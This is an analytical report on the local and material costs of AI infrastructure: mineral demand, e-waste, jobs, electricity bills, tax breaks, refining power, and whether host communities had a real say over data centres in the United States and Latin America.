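Traders expect AI to need much more tantalum than the amount in standard servers would suggest, because AI servers need compact parts that can handle a lot of power. A standard server contains 0.3 grams, so even 15 million of them would need only 4.5 tonnes. One trader told Argus that spending on capacitors could be less than 1 per cent of AI spending and still exceed anything the market had seen. One per cent of the $520 billion that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon planned for 2026 is about $5 billion. The United States used an estimated $190 million worth of tantalum in 2025, although a finished capacitor costs far more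 than the metal in it.

AI's demand could also do harm by raising the price of coltan, even if the mine produces no more of it. In allAfrica's *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (2026), the campaign group Global Witness argues that higher prices make it more lucrative to control the mines. United Nations investigators found that M23 collected at least $800,000 a month by taxing Rubaya's coltan. If that income rose in line with the price, it would now exceed $2 million a month, but whether this has happened is unknown because the investigators' estimate predates the price rise. Neither method captures this kind of harm if researchers count only tonnes.

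The gap between average and marginal attribution differs from metal to metal. For copper, data centres' share of growth is much larger than their share of use. The IEA's 2026 outlook projects that world copper demand will grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040. If it grows evenly, demand in 2030 will be roughly 2.8 million tonnes higher than in 2024. The 512,000 tonnes for data centres would equal about 18 per cent of that increase, but their true share of the growth is lower because they already used some copper in 2024. People living beside a proposed copper mine have more reason to care about data centres' share of growth than about their 2 per cent share of use.

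Data centres account for a larger share of demand for gallium than for any other metal in the IEA's estimates, but this demand probably causes very little extra mining. Because gallium is a by-product, refiners can respond to a higher price by extracting more of it from ore they were going to process anyway, though the extra refining may pollute.

Average attribution is better for dividing a clean-up bill, because all the buyers' shares add up to 100 per cent, while marginal attribution is better for estimating what would change if AI grew more slowly. A company that cites only its small share of world demand has addressed its share of the bill, but not what slower growth in AI would change.

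### When the hardware becomes waste

Electronic waste is easier to attribute to AI than harm from mining, because a discarded AI server is plainly AI's waste, but the amount is hard to estimate. The projection that AI could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of it a year by 2030 looks very high compared with sales.

Computing equipment can become obsolete four to six years after installation, according to the IEA, so much of the waste in 2030 will be hardware sold in about 2025. Nvidia sold more than a million AI cards in each quarter of that year, or at least 4 million in all. Servers often hold eight cards, and an eight-card server weighs roughly 130 kilograms:

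4 million ÷ 8 × 130 kilograms = 65,000 tonnes

Other companies' chips, network equipment, storage and batteries would add to this figure, perhaps multiplying it several times. But the total would have to be almost forty times this figure to reach 2.5 million tonnes. It could be that large only if the projection includes much more than servers, or if companies throw away newer equipment very early. It is safer to treat 2.5 million tonnes as an extreme case than as a forecast.

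Even that amount would be only about 3 per cent of the 82 million tonnes of electronic waste that the United Nations expects the world to produce in 2030. Most of the rest will be products such as household appliances, screens and phones. Servers should also be easier to collect than phones, because a few large companies own so many of them. Those companies will largely determine whether the servers go to a proper recycling plant or to people who take them apart by hand.

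Replacing servers early can look like an environmental improvement, because newer cards do more computing with the same electricity. A company that does this reports lower emissions from its data centres, but mines have to supply more metal and the old cards become waste sooner. Morand and colleagues call this "impact shifting". People near power plants may breathe cleaner air as a result, but people near mines and scrapyards bear more of the harm.

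## Do the places that supply AI gain from it?

A place can be harmed by supplying AI and still gain overall. People who see hosting a data centre as a mutually beneficial trade expect this, while critics of extractivism expect the value to go elsewhere. Economists have measured the local gains from American data centres, which look modest and uneven. Researchers know much less about mining regions, where the best evidence is about what governments can bargain for, with little about what miners' families receive.

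### Jobs and wages near data centres

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, followed American counties before and after their first data centre opened, and compared them with similar counties that had none. In the first three years, a data centre raised employment by about 0.9 per cent, wages by 1.1 per cent and the number of business establishments by 1 per cent. In the longer term, these effects grew to roughly 3.5 per cent for employment, 5 per cent for wages and 4.7 per cent for establishments.

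The gains were concentrated in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 per cent and wages by 5.5 per cent. In less populous counties the effects on jobs and wages were negligible, though unemployment fell slightly. *The economic impact of data centers*, an article from Yue's university, Georgia Tech, explains that a data centre needs contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers, which a city already has but a rural county largely brings in from outside. The data centre itself often has fewer than 100 permanent workers. These findings are discouraging for the places that developers now prefer, since Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that planned sites are in much more sparsely populated districts than older ones.

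Such comparisons can mislead because companies choose where to build. If they pick counties that were about to grow anyway, the comparison will wrongly attribute that growth to the data centre. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Yue and Zeng's method in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*. To address it, they use an instrumental variable, which is something that attracts data centres to a county but has no other effect on its economy.

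In the May 2026 version of their study, these four economists used two measures. The first multiplied a county's proximity to a long-distance fibre-optic cable by the growth of data-centre revenue in China. The second multiplied the county's share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980 by data-centre revenue growth in the rest of the world, excluding the United States. They used foreign growth to represent a worldwide boom that no American county caused.

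Over any one period, Chinese growth is the same for every county, so multiplying by it can't help distinguish one county from another. The comparison therefore depends entirely on cables and graduates, and places with many graduates in 1980 prospered after 1995 for many reasons besides data centres.

The economists also ran a stricter test that compares counties only with others in the same state. The table shows the effect, between 1995 and 2020, of a roughly 2.7-fold rise in a county's data-centre revenue:

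| Outcome | All counties | Within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +3.9% | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Data-processing employment | +29% | +25% |
| Construction employment | +7.1% | +0.3% (not significant) |
| Business establishments | +6.2% | +6.3% |
| House price index (1995 = 100) | +18 points | +14 points |
| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | +0.9 cents | +0.1 cents (not significant) |

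The study labels the electricity figures as approximate percentages, but they are probably dollars. The average county's increase over the 25 years is given as 0.038, which can't be 3.8 per cent because American electricity prices rose by about half, but does match the actual rise of just under 4 cents. Either way, most of the effect disappears in the stricter test, which suggests that much of it came from differences between states.

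In a later version, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35194, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both instruments. They now use places where the terrain made long cable routes cheap to build and places with an access point to the fibre network. The new instrument does not systematically predict how counties fared before the data-centre boom, which is reassuring. They still find more jobs, more businesses and higher wages. They also find lasting increases in house prices and public water withdrawals, and later increases in electricity prices.

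In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) compared each of 93 counties with a weighted mix of counties that had the same employment history but no large data centre. They found that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 per cent, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, and wages rose by about 3 per cent. Their estimates varied a good deal with the comparison they used.

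Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* revises the earlier results by comparing places where companies had built data centres with places where companies had announced one and cancelled it. The cancelled sites should be a closer match because they had also attracted a developer. In this comparison, wages did not change, house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent, and a typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs in data processing and telecommunications. The nearest equivalent to that job figure in the earlier version is about 500 jobs in the information sector, not the 4,400. The new comparison is limited by its reliance on only 52 cancelled projects, some of which may have failed because the place had problems.

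Other studies have found no local gains. Garcia-Appendini, Mihet and Feher (2025), in *Is AI Trained on Public Money?*, detected no local spillovers from the growth in data centres' energy use between 2010 and 2023. Bahar and Wright cite a 2024 study of Texas that found no measurable effect on total employment.

A county that hosts a data center will probably gain some jobs, and more if it is part of a city, but far fewer than the totals in industry reports such as PwC's. Those totals include jobs at suppliers and local services, which can far outnumber the direct jobs, as *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains. They also don't subtract the work that the same people would have done otherwise.

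Many of the jobs that data centers bring are temporary. According to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditors, about 1,500 people work on a typical building at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. Once the building opens, it has around 50 full-time workers.

Higher house prices benefit homeowners and hurt people who want to buy. They probably raise rents too. If the data centre does not raise a rural tenant's wages, that tenant could end up worse off while the county's average household gets richer.

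### Electricity bills

Yue and Zeng found that retail electricity prices rose by about 5 per cent after a data centre opened. They could measure this only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, and they are less sure of it than of their other results. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) looked at whole states and estimated that data-centre growth between 2019 and 2024 had instead lowered the average household's electricity rate by 6 per cent.

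Their explanation is that much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, each of which costs another 4 cents to generate. Customers pay 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 for the fixed costs and 4 for generation. If data centres buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the cost of generation rises to 4.2 cents, the fixed costs fall to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and the price falls to 12.5 cents. But if the utility also has to spend an extra $300 million a year on new plants and power lines, the price rises to 15 cents.

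So both findings could be right, for different places. Watten and colleagues also had to account for the fact that companies choose where to build. They used the length of highway planned for each state in 1947 as an instrument. It only weakly predicts where data centres went, but their statistical test allows for this. Watten works at the Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded largely by utilities.

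Watten and colleagues warn that limits on new supply could reverse the effect. Virginia's auditors found in 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of the grid's costs, but expected the industry's growth to add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040, before inflation. *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve working paper, estimates that wholesale prices have risen by 3 to 5 per cent so far, and that the increase could reach 50 per cent by 2028 if companies build what they have proposed and use it heavily.

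### Tax revenue and tax breaks

Local governments tax a data centre's buildings and servers as property. University of Georgia researchers reviewed a few projects near Atlanta and described a typical three-building complex worth more than $2 billion. Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), the state auditors' summary of the researchers' report, puts the complex's yearly property tax bill at $33.6 million. Local governments would waive $5.9 million of that and collect the rest.

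Tax revenue of $27.8 million would amount to $28 per resident in a county of a million people, but $2,780 per resident in a county of 10,000. A rural county that gains hardly any jobs could therefore still gain a great deal in tax, provided its officials don't negotiate the tax away. JLARC found that in five Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent.

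The state's own budget usually fares much worse. At least 35 states offer tax breaks aimed at data centres, and many let companies buy servers without paying sales tax. Georgia gave up $474 million this way in the 2025 financial year. The University of Georgia researchers concluded that 70 per cent of the state's data centres would have come anyway. The other 30 per cent brought in $41.5 million of state tax, or about 9 cents for every dollar given up. (The auditors' summary gives the return as 4 per cent.)

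In Virginia, two official bodies have published results that look contradictory. JLARC's latest finding is that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers returns 22 cents per dollar, counting only state revenue (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). The exemption cost more than $4 billion over five years (Scott, *JLARC*, 2026). But the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) estimates that each dollar of tax waived in 2024 and 2025 will bring in about $1.70 within five years.

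Most of the $1.70 goes to local governments. The state gets 53 cents, so it loses money by the department's figures too, even if no data centre would have come without the exemption. The department also relied on numbers that the companies reported and nobody checked.

Whether state and local governments gain when taken together depends on how many data centres would have come anyway. The department assumes that the exemption was responsible for 90 per cent of the investment. With the exemption, governments collect $5.35 billion and waive $3.23 billion, which leaves $2.11 billion. Without it, they would collect both amounts, but only from the companies that still came:

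| Share of investment due to the exemption | Revenue without the exemption | Gain or loss from having it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the department's assumption) | $0.86 billion | +$1.25 billion |
| 75% | $2.14 billion | about zero |
| 30% (the estimate for Georgia) | $6.01 billion | −$3.9 billion |

Nobody knows what share of Virginia's data-centre investment came because of its tax exemption. JLARC has used estimates of 90 to 100 per cent. Bahar and Wright are more doubtful, because incentives amount to only about 2 per cent of construction investment in counties that host the big technology companies' own data centres. They think power, land and fibre matter more to those companies. A high share also partly reflects competition between states. If Virginia's exemption attracts a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Ohio, Virginia may gain while the two states together collect less tax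 than if neither offered an exemption.

The exemptions have also grown far beyond what legislators expected. When Texas created its exemption, lawmakers thought it would cost at most $14 million in the next two-year budget, but the state now projects more than $3 billion for 2028–29 (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*). Texas officials had audited only 20 of the 138 qualifying data centres and found that six were breaking the rules (Cobler, 2026, *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break*).

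Within each state, the host county gets the property tax, while people in every other county share the cost of the exemption and get little back. Some legislators now think they can get better terms. Maine has barred data centres from state tax incentives, and the Virginia delegate Vivian Watts says "We have leverage we never had before" in Kutner's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026).

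### From ore to chip

A value chain is the series of steps that turn raw material into a finished service, along with the value added and the power held at each step. For AI, it runs from mines through refineries and chip factories to the cloud companies that sell computing.

Metals make up very little of a server's price. At recent prices, the metals in a standard server are worth roughly $200, and just over a gram of gold accounts for most of that. The server sells for several thousand dollars, and an AI server can cost a hundred times as much. Even if mining countries refined all their own ore, they would receive only a small part of what a data-centre operator pays for a server.

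Refining matters more for the power it gives. It requires chemical plants, skilled staff and years of practice. If several countries mine a metal but only one refines it, the miners compete to sell to that country, and manufacturers depend on it for supply. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), the largest refining country's share of supply averaged 70 per cent across the main energy minerals in 2025, up from 68 per cent in 2020. China refines more than 90 per cent of gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths.

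New mines elsewhere won't quickly change this. The IEA expects announced projects outside China to be able to mine nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035, but to refine less than 40,000 tonnes. Their capacity for making metals, alloys and magnets would be only about 18,000 tonnes. At least a fifth of the newly mined material would therefore still have to be refined in China or at plants not yet announced.

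Refining isn't always profitable, though. When too many smelters compete for too little ore, their margins can shrink to nothing, as they recently have in copper. Refining also pollutes. China's power in rare earths came with the waste lake at Baotou, and a country that wants the same power would also have to store its refining waste.

In 2020 Indonesia banned the export of raw nickel ore, so companies that wanted the nickel had to process it there. Indonesia is now the world's leading supplier of refined nickel. But Chinese companies own much of the refining industry, so part of the profit has left the country, and many of the plants run on coal power, which pollutes the local air.

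### Congo's cobalt quotas

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt. In February 2025, when the price was very low, the government stopped cobalt exports. In October it replaced the ban with quotas, set at 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of the roughly 220,000 tonnes the country produced in 2024.

To earn as much from the smaller amount, Congo needed the price to rise by a factor of about 2.3:

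220,000 ÷ 96,600 ≈ 2.3

The price of cobalt more than doubled within a year, so the country could sell far less of it for roughly the same money and keep the rest for later. The IEA had projected that supply from existing and announced mines would fall just over 15 per cent short of demand, but it has raised that figure to more than 25 per cent because of the quotas.

Congo is among the poorest countries, yet it changed the price of cobalt, which carmakers and governments badly want. It had the bargaining power to do so because it held most of the supply, and cobalt is hard to replace at short notice. This counts against the simplest version of the extraction argument, in which poor countries have to take whatever terms buyers offer.

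Few exporters are in that position. If Argentina cut its lithium exports, buyers could turn to Australia or Chile. Copper comes from many countries. Congo can't even use the same method for its coltan, because M23 rebels control the mines at Rubaya. Its power over cobalt may not last, because battery makers are already switching to iron-based batteries, which contain no cobalt. The IEA says this has slowed the growth in cobalt demand, and a high price gives battery makers another reason to switch.

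Cobalt is also a battery metal, and AI uses little of it. The quotas show that a supplier can have power over its customers, but most of the customers here are carmakers. China has that kind of power over the minerals that matter most in chips, such as gallium, and critics of extraction don't usually regard China as a victim.

### What reaches the mining towns

A government can get a higher price for minerals without any of the money reaching the people near the mine. Congo's mining law at least sets out how to share it. The state takes a 10 per cent royalty on cobalt, of which half goes to the central government, a quarter to the province, 15 per cent to local authorities and 10 per cent to a fund for future generations. Companies must also spend 0.3 per cent of their turnover on community projects. If officials and companies follow the law, $100 of exported cobalt provides $1.50 for local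 authorities and 30 cents for community projects.

These payments depend on the value of sales, so a higher price per tonne makes up for lower exports but leaves the local share roughly unchanged. The quotas also won't do much for the environment around the mines, because most Congolese cobalt is mined with copper, and companies can keep digging for copper and store the cobalt they aren't allowed to sell. People who dig cobalt by hand could lose out, because a trader without a quota has less reason to buy from them.

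Tubaro found that mining brings Madagascar's government very little revenue. A state's bargaining power does little for a village unless the state collects the money and passes it on. No county-level studies like the American ones exist for Congo's cobalt belt, so the size of any gain to residents is mostly guesswork.

### Who gets to use AI

More than 90 per cent of specialised AI computing is in the United States and China. Those two countries therefore get most of the construction work and tax revenue from it, and their governments could cut off users abroad. A university in Kinshasa that wants to train its own model has to rent foreign computers, pay in dollars and accept the owner's terms.

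People don't have to live near a data centre to use one. A student in Congo with a phone and a connection can ask a chatbot the same questions as a student in California, often for free. Most countries also avoid some of the harm, because the towns that lose water or are exposed to turbine exhaust are mostly in the few countries where data centres are concentrated. A country with no data centres can use AI without using its own water to cool them.

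Remote access to AI is worth less where people lack electricity or can't afford a subscription. Only about a fifth of Congolese people have electricity. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, more than a third of the country's average income per person. Free services help, but only people who have power and a signal.

Even if everyone could use AI, access would not compensate people for the harms of supplying it. Someone beside a cobalt mine in Congo would get the same chatbot as someone in Kenya, which mines no cobalt, but would also live with the damage from mining. Cheap access for everyone weakens the complaint that the benefits of AI stay in rich countries, but not the complaint that some people bear more of the harm than others.

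## Did the host communities have a real choice?

The argument that hosting AI is a fair trade depends on consent, and consent means little from people who could not have refused. A community has a real choice only if it has four things:

- information about what the project is, who is behind it and what it will use
- time to check that information and organise before the decision
- a say that can change the result, because someone with the power to refuse or alter the project has to listen
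- an acceptable alternative, so that refusing would not leave people in serious trouble

The ship's captain who paid £5,000 for an anchor knew the price and could have said no. His choice failed only the fourth test, because he might have lost his ship if he had refused. It also matters who made the choice, since a government may be free to turn a project away while the people living beside the site have no say.

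### Four disputes in Latin America

Google announced a data centre in Canelones, in southern Uruguay, in 2020. A court sided with an NGO and ordered the environment ministry to publish how much water the site would use, but the ministry appealed, saying the figure was a trade secret, according to BNamericas' *Google's Uruguay datacenter plans running into water trouble*. The figure eventually disclosed was 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home.

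The dispute peaked in 2023, when the state water company was mixing salty estuary water into Montevideo's supply. Quaiser and Mergenthaler (2025), in *How AI boom is impacting Latin America, US*, call the drought the country's worst in 75 years and report that people protested about the lack of public consultation as well as the water. One critic told the news site Context that the water would be "squandered". According to BNamericas, Google withdrew the plan and the ministry approved a new one with one data centre instead of two, a third of the capacity, and air cooling that uses no water. The protesters succeeded in cutting the project's planned water use, but air cooling needs more electricity.

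Uruguay's later projects have drawn the same complaint. In September 2026, experts and activists were still saying there was very little information about data centres, according to la diaria's *¿Quién paga los costos?” y “hay muy poca información* (2026). A month later, President Yamandú Orsi announced a 500-megawatt data-centre park, to be built partly in Canelones by the Spanish company Solaria. TeleSemana's *Uruguay recibe US$ 5.700 millones en inversiones para crear un parque tecnológico* (2026) says the government presented the $5.7 billion plan as the largest investment in the country's history. At full power, the park would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a third of Uruguay's current electricity use.

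In Cerrillos, the Santiago district where Google planned another data centre, residents had better information because the company's own environmental report gave the water use. They voted against the project, but the vote was not binding, and the authorities granted an environmental permit in 2020. Opponents went to court, and in February 2024 Chile's Second Environmental Court partly reversed the permit and required the assessment to include the effects of climate change. Central Chile had been in drought since 2010, and an aquifer that could spare the water under past rainfall might not be able to in a drier future. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) treats the ruling as a matter of environmental justice.

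That September Google said it would start again with a new application for an air-cooled design. Firmin's (2026) opinion piece in *Communities vs. Datacentres* counts Google's pause in Chile among the successes of protest. But the court found fault only with the way officials had assessed this data centre. It did not say that residents could refuse one, and a better assessment could still lead to a permit.

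Data centres came to the Mexican state of Querétaro as several separate projects, so residents had no single one to fight. Microsoft opened data centres there in 2024 and Amazon in 2025, and in September 2025 the federal government announced that the American company CloudHQ would build another campus for $4.8 billion. Valdivia could not find out even how much water the state's data centres use. The Indigenous community of Maconí agreed in 2006 to let the government pipe its spring water to industrial parks, but nobody could have told its people then which industries would come. The state already had car and aerospace factories and could have turned some data centres away, whereas Maconí had no substitute for its springs.

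The Anacé, an Indigenous people in north-eastern Brazil, are in a dispute over a data centre that the wind-power company Casa dos Ventos is developing for TikTok at Caucaia, in the state of Ceará. In December 2025 TikTok announced an investment of more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion). The state's environmental agency licensed the project after a simplified report instead of a full impact study. Anacé leaders say nobody consulted them first. The developer says the site is outside any recognised Indigenous land and that closed-loop cooling will need little water.

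Neither reply settles the complaint. The Anacé regard the area as traditional territory, and the government has not finished marking out their land. Brazil has ratified the Indigenous rights treaty, Convention 169, which requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples regardless of who holds title to the land. If the Anacé are right that the project affects them, officials should have consulted them before issuing the licence, even if the data centre uses hardly any water.

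The four cases compare like this:

| | Information | Time | A say that could change the result | Acceptable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canelones, Uruguay | Only after a court case | Yes, because the plan took years | Over size and cooling | Yes |
| Cerrillos, Chile | Yes, from the company's report | Yes | Yes, through a court | Probably |
| Maconí, Mexico | Not about data centres | Only in 2006 | Only in 2006 | No |
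| The Anacé, Brazil | Partial | Not before the licence, by their account | Not before the licence | Unclear |

Residents of Canelones and Cerrillos changed the plans because they could go to court and because a famous company wanted a particular site. Ordinary planning procedure had not given them enough say. The two Indigenous communities did worst, even though they have the strongest legal claims to consultation.

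### Confidentiality agreements in the United States

American towns and counties usually control zoning, so their residents are more likely to have a real say. But residents often lack information, because developers ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before talks begin.

Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and Viktor Newby, a student, sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre. They found at least one non-disclosure agreement (NDA) in 25 of the 31 localities, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that officials had signed NDAs in most cases, often while dealing with what looked like shell companies. In Wisconsin, officials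 signed NDAs for four of seven large projects, WPR reports, and the city of Beaver Dam kept a Meta data centre hidden for more than a year. When a developer asked North Mankato, Minnesota, to sign an NDA, the city agreed within five minutes, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune.

Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes a deal in Boyce, Louisiana, which has about 1,000 people. Dallas-based Applied Digital is building a $3.6 billion data centre there that will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase. Some officials signed nondisclosure agreements as early as December 2024, under code names such as "Project Lightning". The signers included at least five state senators and every member of the board that negotiated the deal. Residents heard rumours in late 2025, but officials either told them the details were confidential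 or did not answer. The board approved the deal on 23 April 2026 in a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May.

At a town hall meeting in June, officials said an environmental study had found that the effects would be negligible. The crowd booed after they admitted that they would not release the study.

Susan Bourgeois, who runs the state's economic development agency, defended the confidentiality agreements, saying that companies would not negotiate without them and that they let her agency bring more people into the talks. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said the main reason for them was securities law. News of a planned site can move a listed company's share price, so officials who know about the site could break insider-trading rules by accident. Cummins also conceded that the secrecy "just feels sneaky to people".

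The securities argument is a good reason to keep quiet before an announcement, but it does not explain why the environmental study stayed secret afterwards. Bourgeois's claim that deals need secrecy is too strong. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data centre without a nondisclosure agreement, and its government put the water, power and land documents online. Officials in the parts of Wyoming with the most data centres also said they had never signed one (McFarland, 2026, *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements*).

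Secrecy also weakens the bargaining position of the officials who agree to it. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) says secrecy can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies, or play one location off against another. Two counties competing for the same data centre might both demand better terms if they could compare offers, but a county that has agreed to secrecy cannot discuss its offer with the other.

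In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned the agencies he oversees from using nondisclosure agreements on data-centre projects, and legislators in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio have introduced bills against them. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* recommends that local governments pass their own bans.

Opponents care about whether communities had a choice almost as much as they care about resources. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted opponents' arguments on Reddit into themes. The most common was water and electricity, at 43 per cent, followed by local resistance and secrecy, at 34 per cent. The sample was only about 240 items, and Reddit users are not typical residents.

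### Twelve days' notice

Residents can learn about a project from the press if journalists know about it. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) covers 2,191 projects and includes a search for early local news in 191 counties. By the month a project first appeared in the records, journalists had covered it in 60 per cent of the counties with at least three news outlets, but in only 40 per cent of those with fewer. In 15 counties, a news report gave the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, with a median notice of 12 days. Residents took part in 11 of those counties.

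Twelve days' notice gives residents enough time to organize a large turnout at a public hearing, but not to commission a groundwater study. By the time they are notified, the developer may have spent a year buying land and talking with the utility, and officials who have worked on the deal have reasons to defend it.

Residents can lose even when they have time to organise and many supporters. In Coweta County, Georgia, more than 8,000 people joined a Facebook group against a data centre of 4.9 million square feet. Shah (2026) reports in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S* that the county's board approved it by three votes to two, citing its long-term financial benefits. Opponents have gone to court. In Utah, according to the energy writer Robert Bryce, three county commissioners left a hearing when the crowd began to chant, continued on Zoom from the next room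 and unanimously approved a huge data centre. The Coweta vote may still have been fair. A board elected by 160,000 people can reasonably weigh their taxes against the neighbours' objections, provided it listens to the objections first. It is hard to call the Utah vote fair, because the commissioners left the room while residents were protesting.

### Moratoria and ballots

Miklian counts 603 moratoria (temporary halts on new approvals) and other restrictions on data centres in 445 US counties, about one in seven, as of October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026, and about nine in ten were still active or had been extended. More than half of the counties had no recorded project when they first acted. According to Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition, likewise found that a rumour could be enough to set off organised resistance.

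New York went furthest. Its legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). On 14 July 2026 she signed an executive order that stops the state from issuing environmental permits for new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, while officials write rules for them. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country and can last until July 2027 (ABC11, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*). Business groups warned that it could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

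Cities and counties are still adding and extending pauses on data centres. Seattle and Spokane have adopted year-long pauses, according to Inside Climate News. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, list several in North Carolina. Raleigh's council voted seven to one on 6 October for a six-month pause on certain large data centres. Durham County adopted a nine-month pause and Orange County a year-long one, and Charlotte has extended its pause to as late as October 2027.

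A moratorium gives a community time to influence future projects, but it often does not stop the one that caused the alarm. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but let two projects already seeking permits continue under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, exempted a data centre already under review.

On 3 November 2026, people in 39 places voted on 42 questions about data centres. The side that wanted to reject or restrict data centres won every vote, with between 60 and 88 per cent. Thirty-two of the results were binding. Most of these places had voted Republican in the 2024 presidential election. Such questions tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results do not show how an average county would vote. Still, seven of the questions asked voters to endorse development, and voters rejected all seven.

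A state can take the decision away from local communities. Fortune (2026) cites a West Virginia law that prevents local governments from regulating large data centres. Residents can vote out their county commissioners, but the commissioners no longer have the power that residents want them to use. Miklian found 438 state bills on data centres, most with legislative action in 2025 or 2026, so local victories may not last.

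### What Americans think

National surveys help to show whether the protesters are a noisy minority. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* asked 8,512 adults in January 2026:

| Effect on | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 4% | 39% |
| Home energy costs | 6% | 38% |
| Quality of life nearby | 6% | 30% |
| Local jobs | 25% | 15% |
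| Local tax revenue | 23% | 12% |

The rest were unsure, saw no effect or had heard nothing about data centres, so opinion was less settled than the ballots suggest. Democrats and younger adults were more negative than Republicans and older adults.

People who had heard a lot about data centres were much more negative about them. Two thirds thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little. Learning more may turn people against data centres, or people who are already worried may read more about them. If the first explanation is right, developers have a motive for secrecy unrelated to securities law.

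People are more negative when asked about a data centre near them. *Working class neighborhoods are resisting data centers at 5 times the rate* (Merchant, 2026) cites a Heatmap survey of more than 4,000 people in which 55 per cent strongly opposed one in their area. Shah cites a Reuters poll from June in which only 14 per cent were comfortable with one nearby. People say similar things about many kinds of large building that they still want built somewhere. The surveys make it hard to dismiss the protesters as unrepresentative, but they can't show whether a particular county was wrong to approve a project.

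### Who resists, and does it work?

Two writers in the socialist magazine Jacobin disagreed about who is protesting against data centres. The sociologist Holly Buck thought educated middle-class people were leading the movement, while Aaron Regunberg of the campaign group Public Citizen thought it was mainly working-class. Geoff Holtzman, a philosopher and data scientist, tested their claims in *Data Center Blocking Ain't Class Warfare*, a study he called "non-rigorous", by matching 1,479 operating, proposed or cancelled data centres to the incomes of their census tracts.

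In the figures Merchant published, 19.0 per cent of data centres in the poorest quarter of tracts met resistance, compared with 3.8 per cent in the richest quarter. This is good evidence that objections don't come only from the well-off. But the quarters include only tracts with data centres, and the poorest quarter includes median incomes of up to $72,000, so many of these places are not very poor. The dataset also includes data centres that were already operating, which tend to be in richer tracts (median income $105,000, against $89,000 for proposed sites). If the resistance rates count them too, some of the gap arises because rich suburbs got their data centres before anyone was protesting.

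A tract's income also doesn't show who in it came to the meetings. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), a report by the consultancy Carbon Direct, looked at seven successful campaigns and found that the communities were close to the American median and slightly whiter. Poorer places may resist more often without winning more often, though seven cases are too few to establish this.

Holtzman also found that 28.2 per cent of contested projects were cancelled or suspended, compared with 5.2 per cent of the others. A gap of this size could appear even if protest had no effect, although TechRadar's *The working class are rallying to oppose data centers* took it to mean that protest is "super effective".

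Suppose companies propose 1,000 data centres, and 200 of them are too big for the local grid. Of those, 40 per cent fail because they can't get power. Of the other 800, 5 per cent fail for various reasons. Residents are more alarmed by big projects, so they oppose three quarters of the oversized ones and a tenth of the rest:

| | Projects | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 150 + 80 = 230 | 60 + 4 = 64 | 28% |
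| Not contested | 50 + 720 = 770 | 20 + 36 = 56 | 7% |

The contested projects fail four times as often, even though the protests did not affect any outcome. The way opposition is recorded could widen the gap further, because a cancellation makes news and reporters then look for opponents to quote. Delay could also widen it, because residents have more time to organise when a project is stuck for lack of money.

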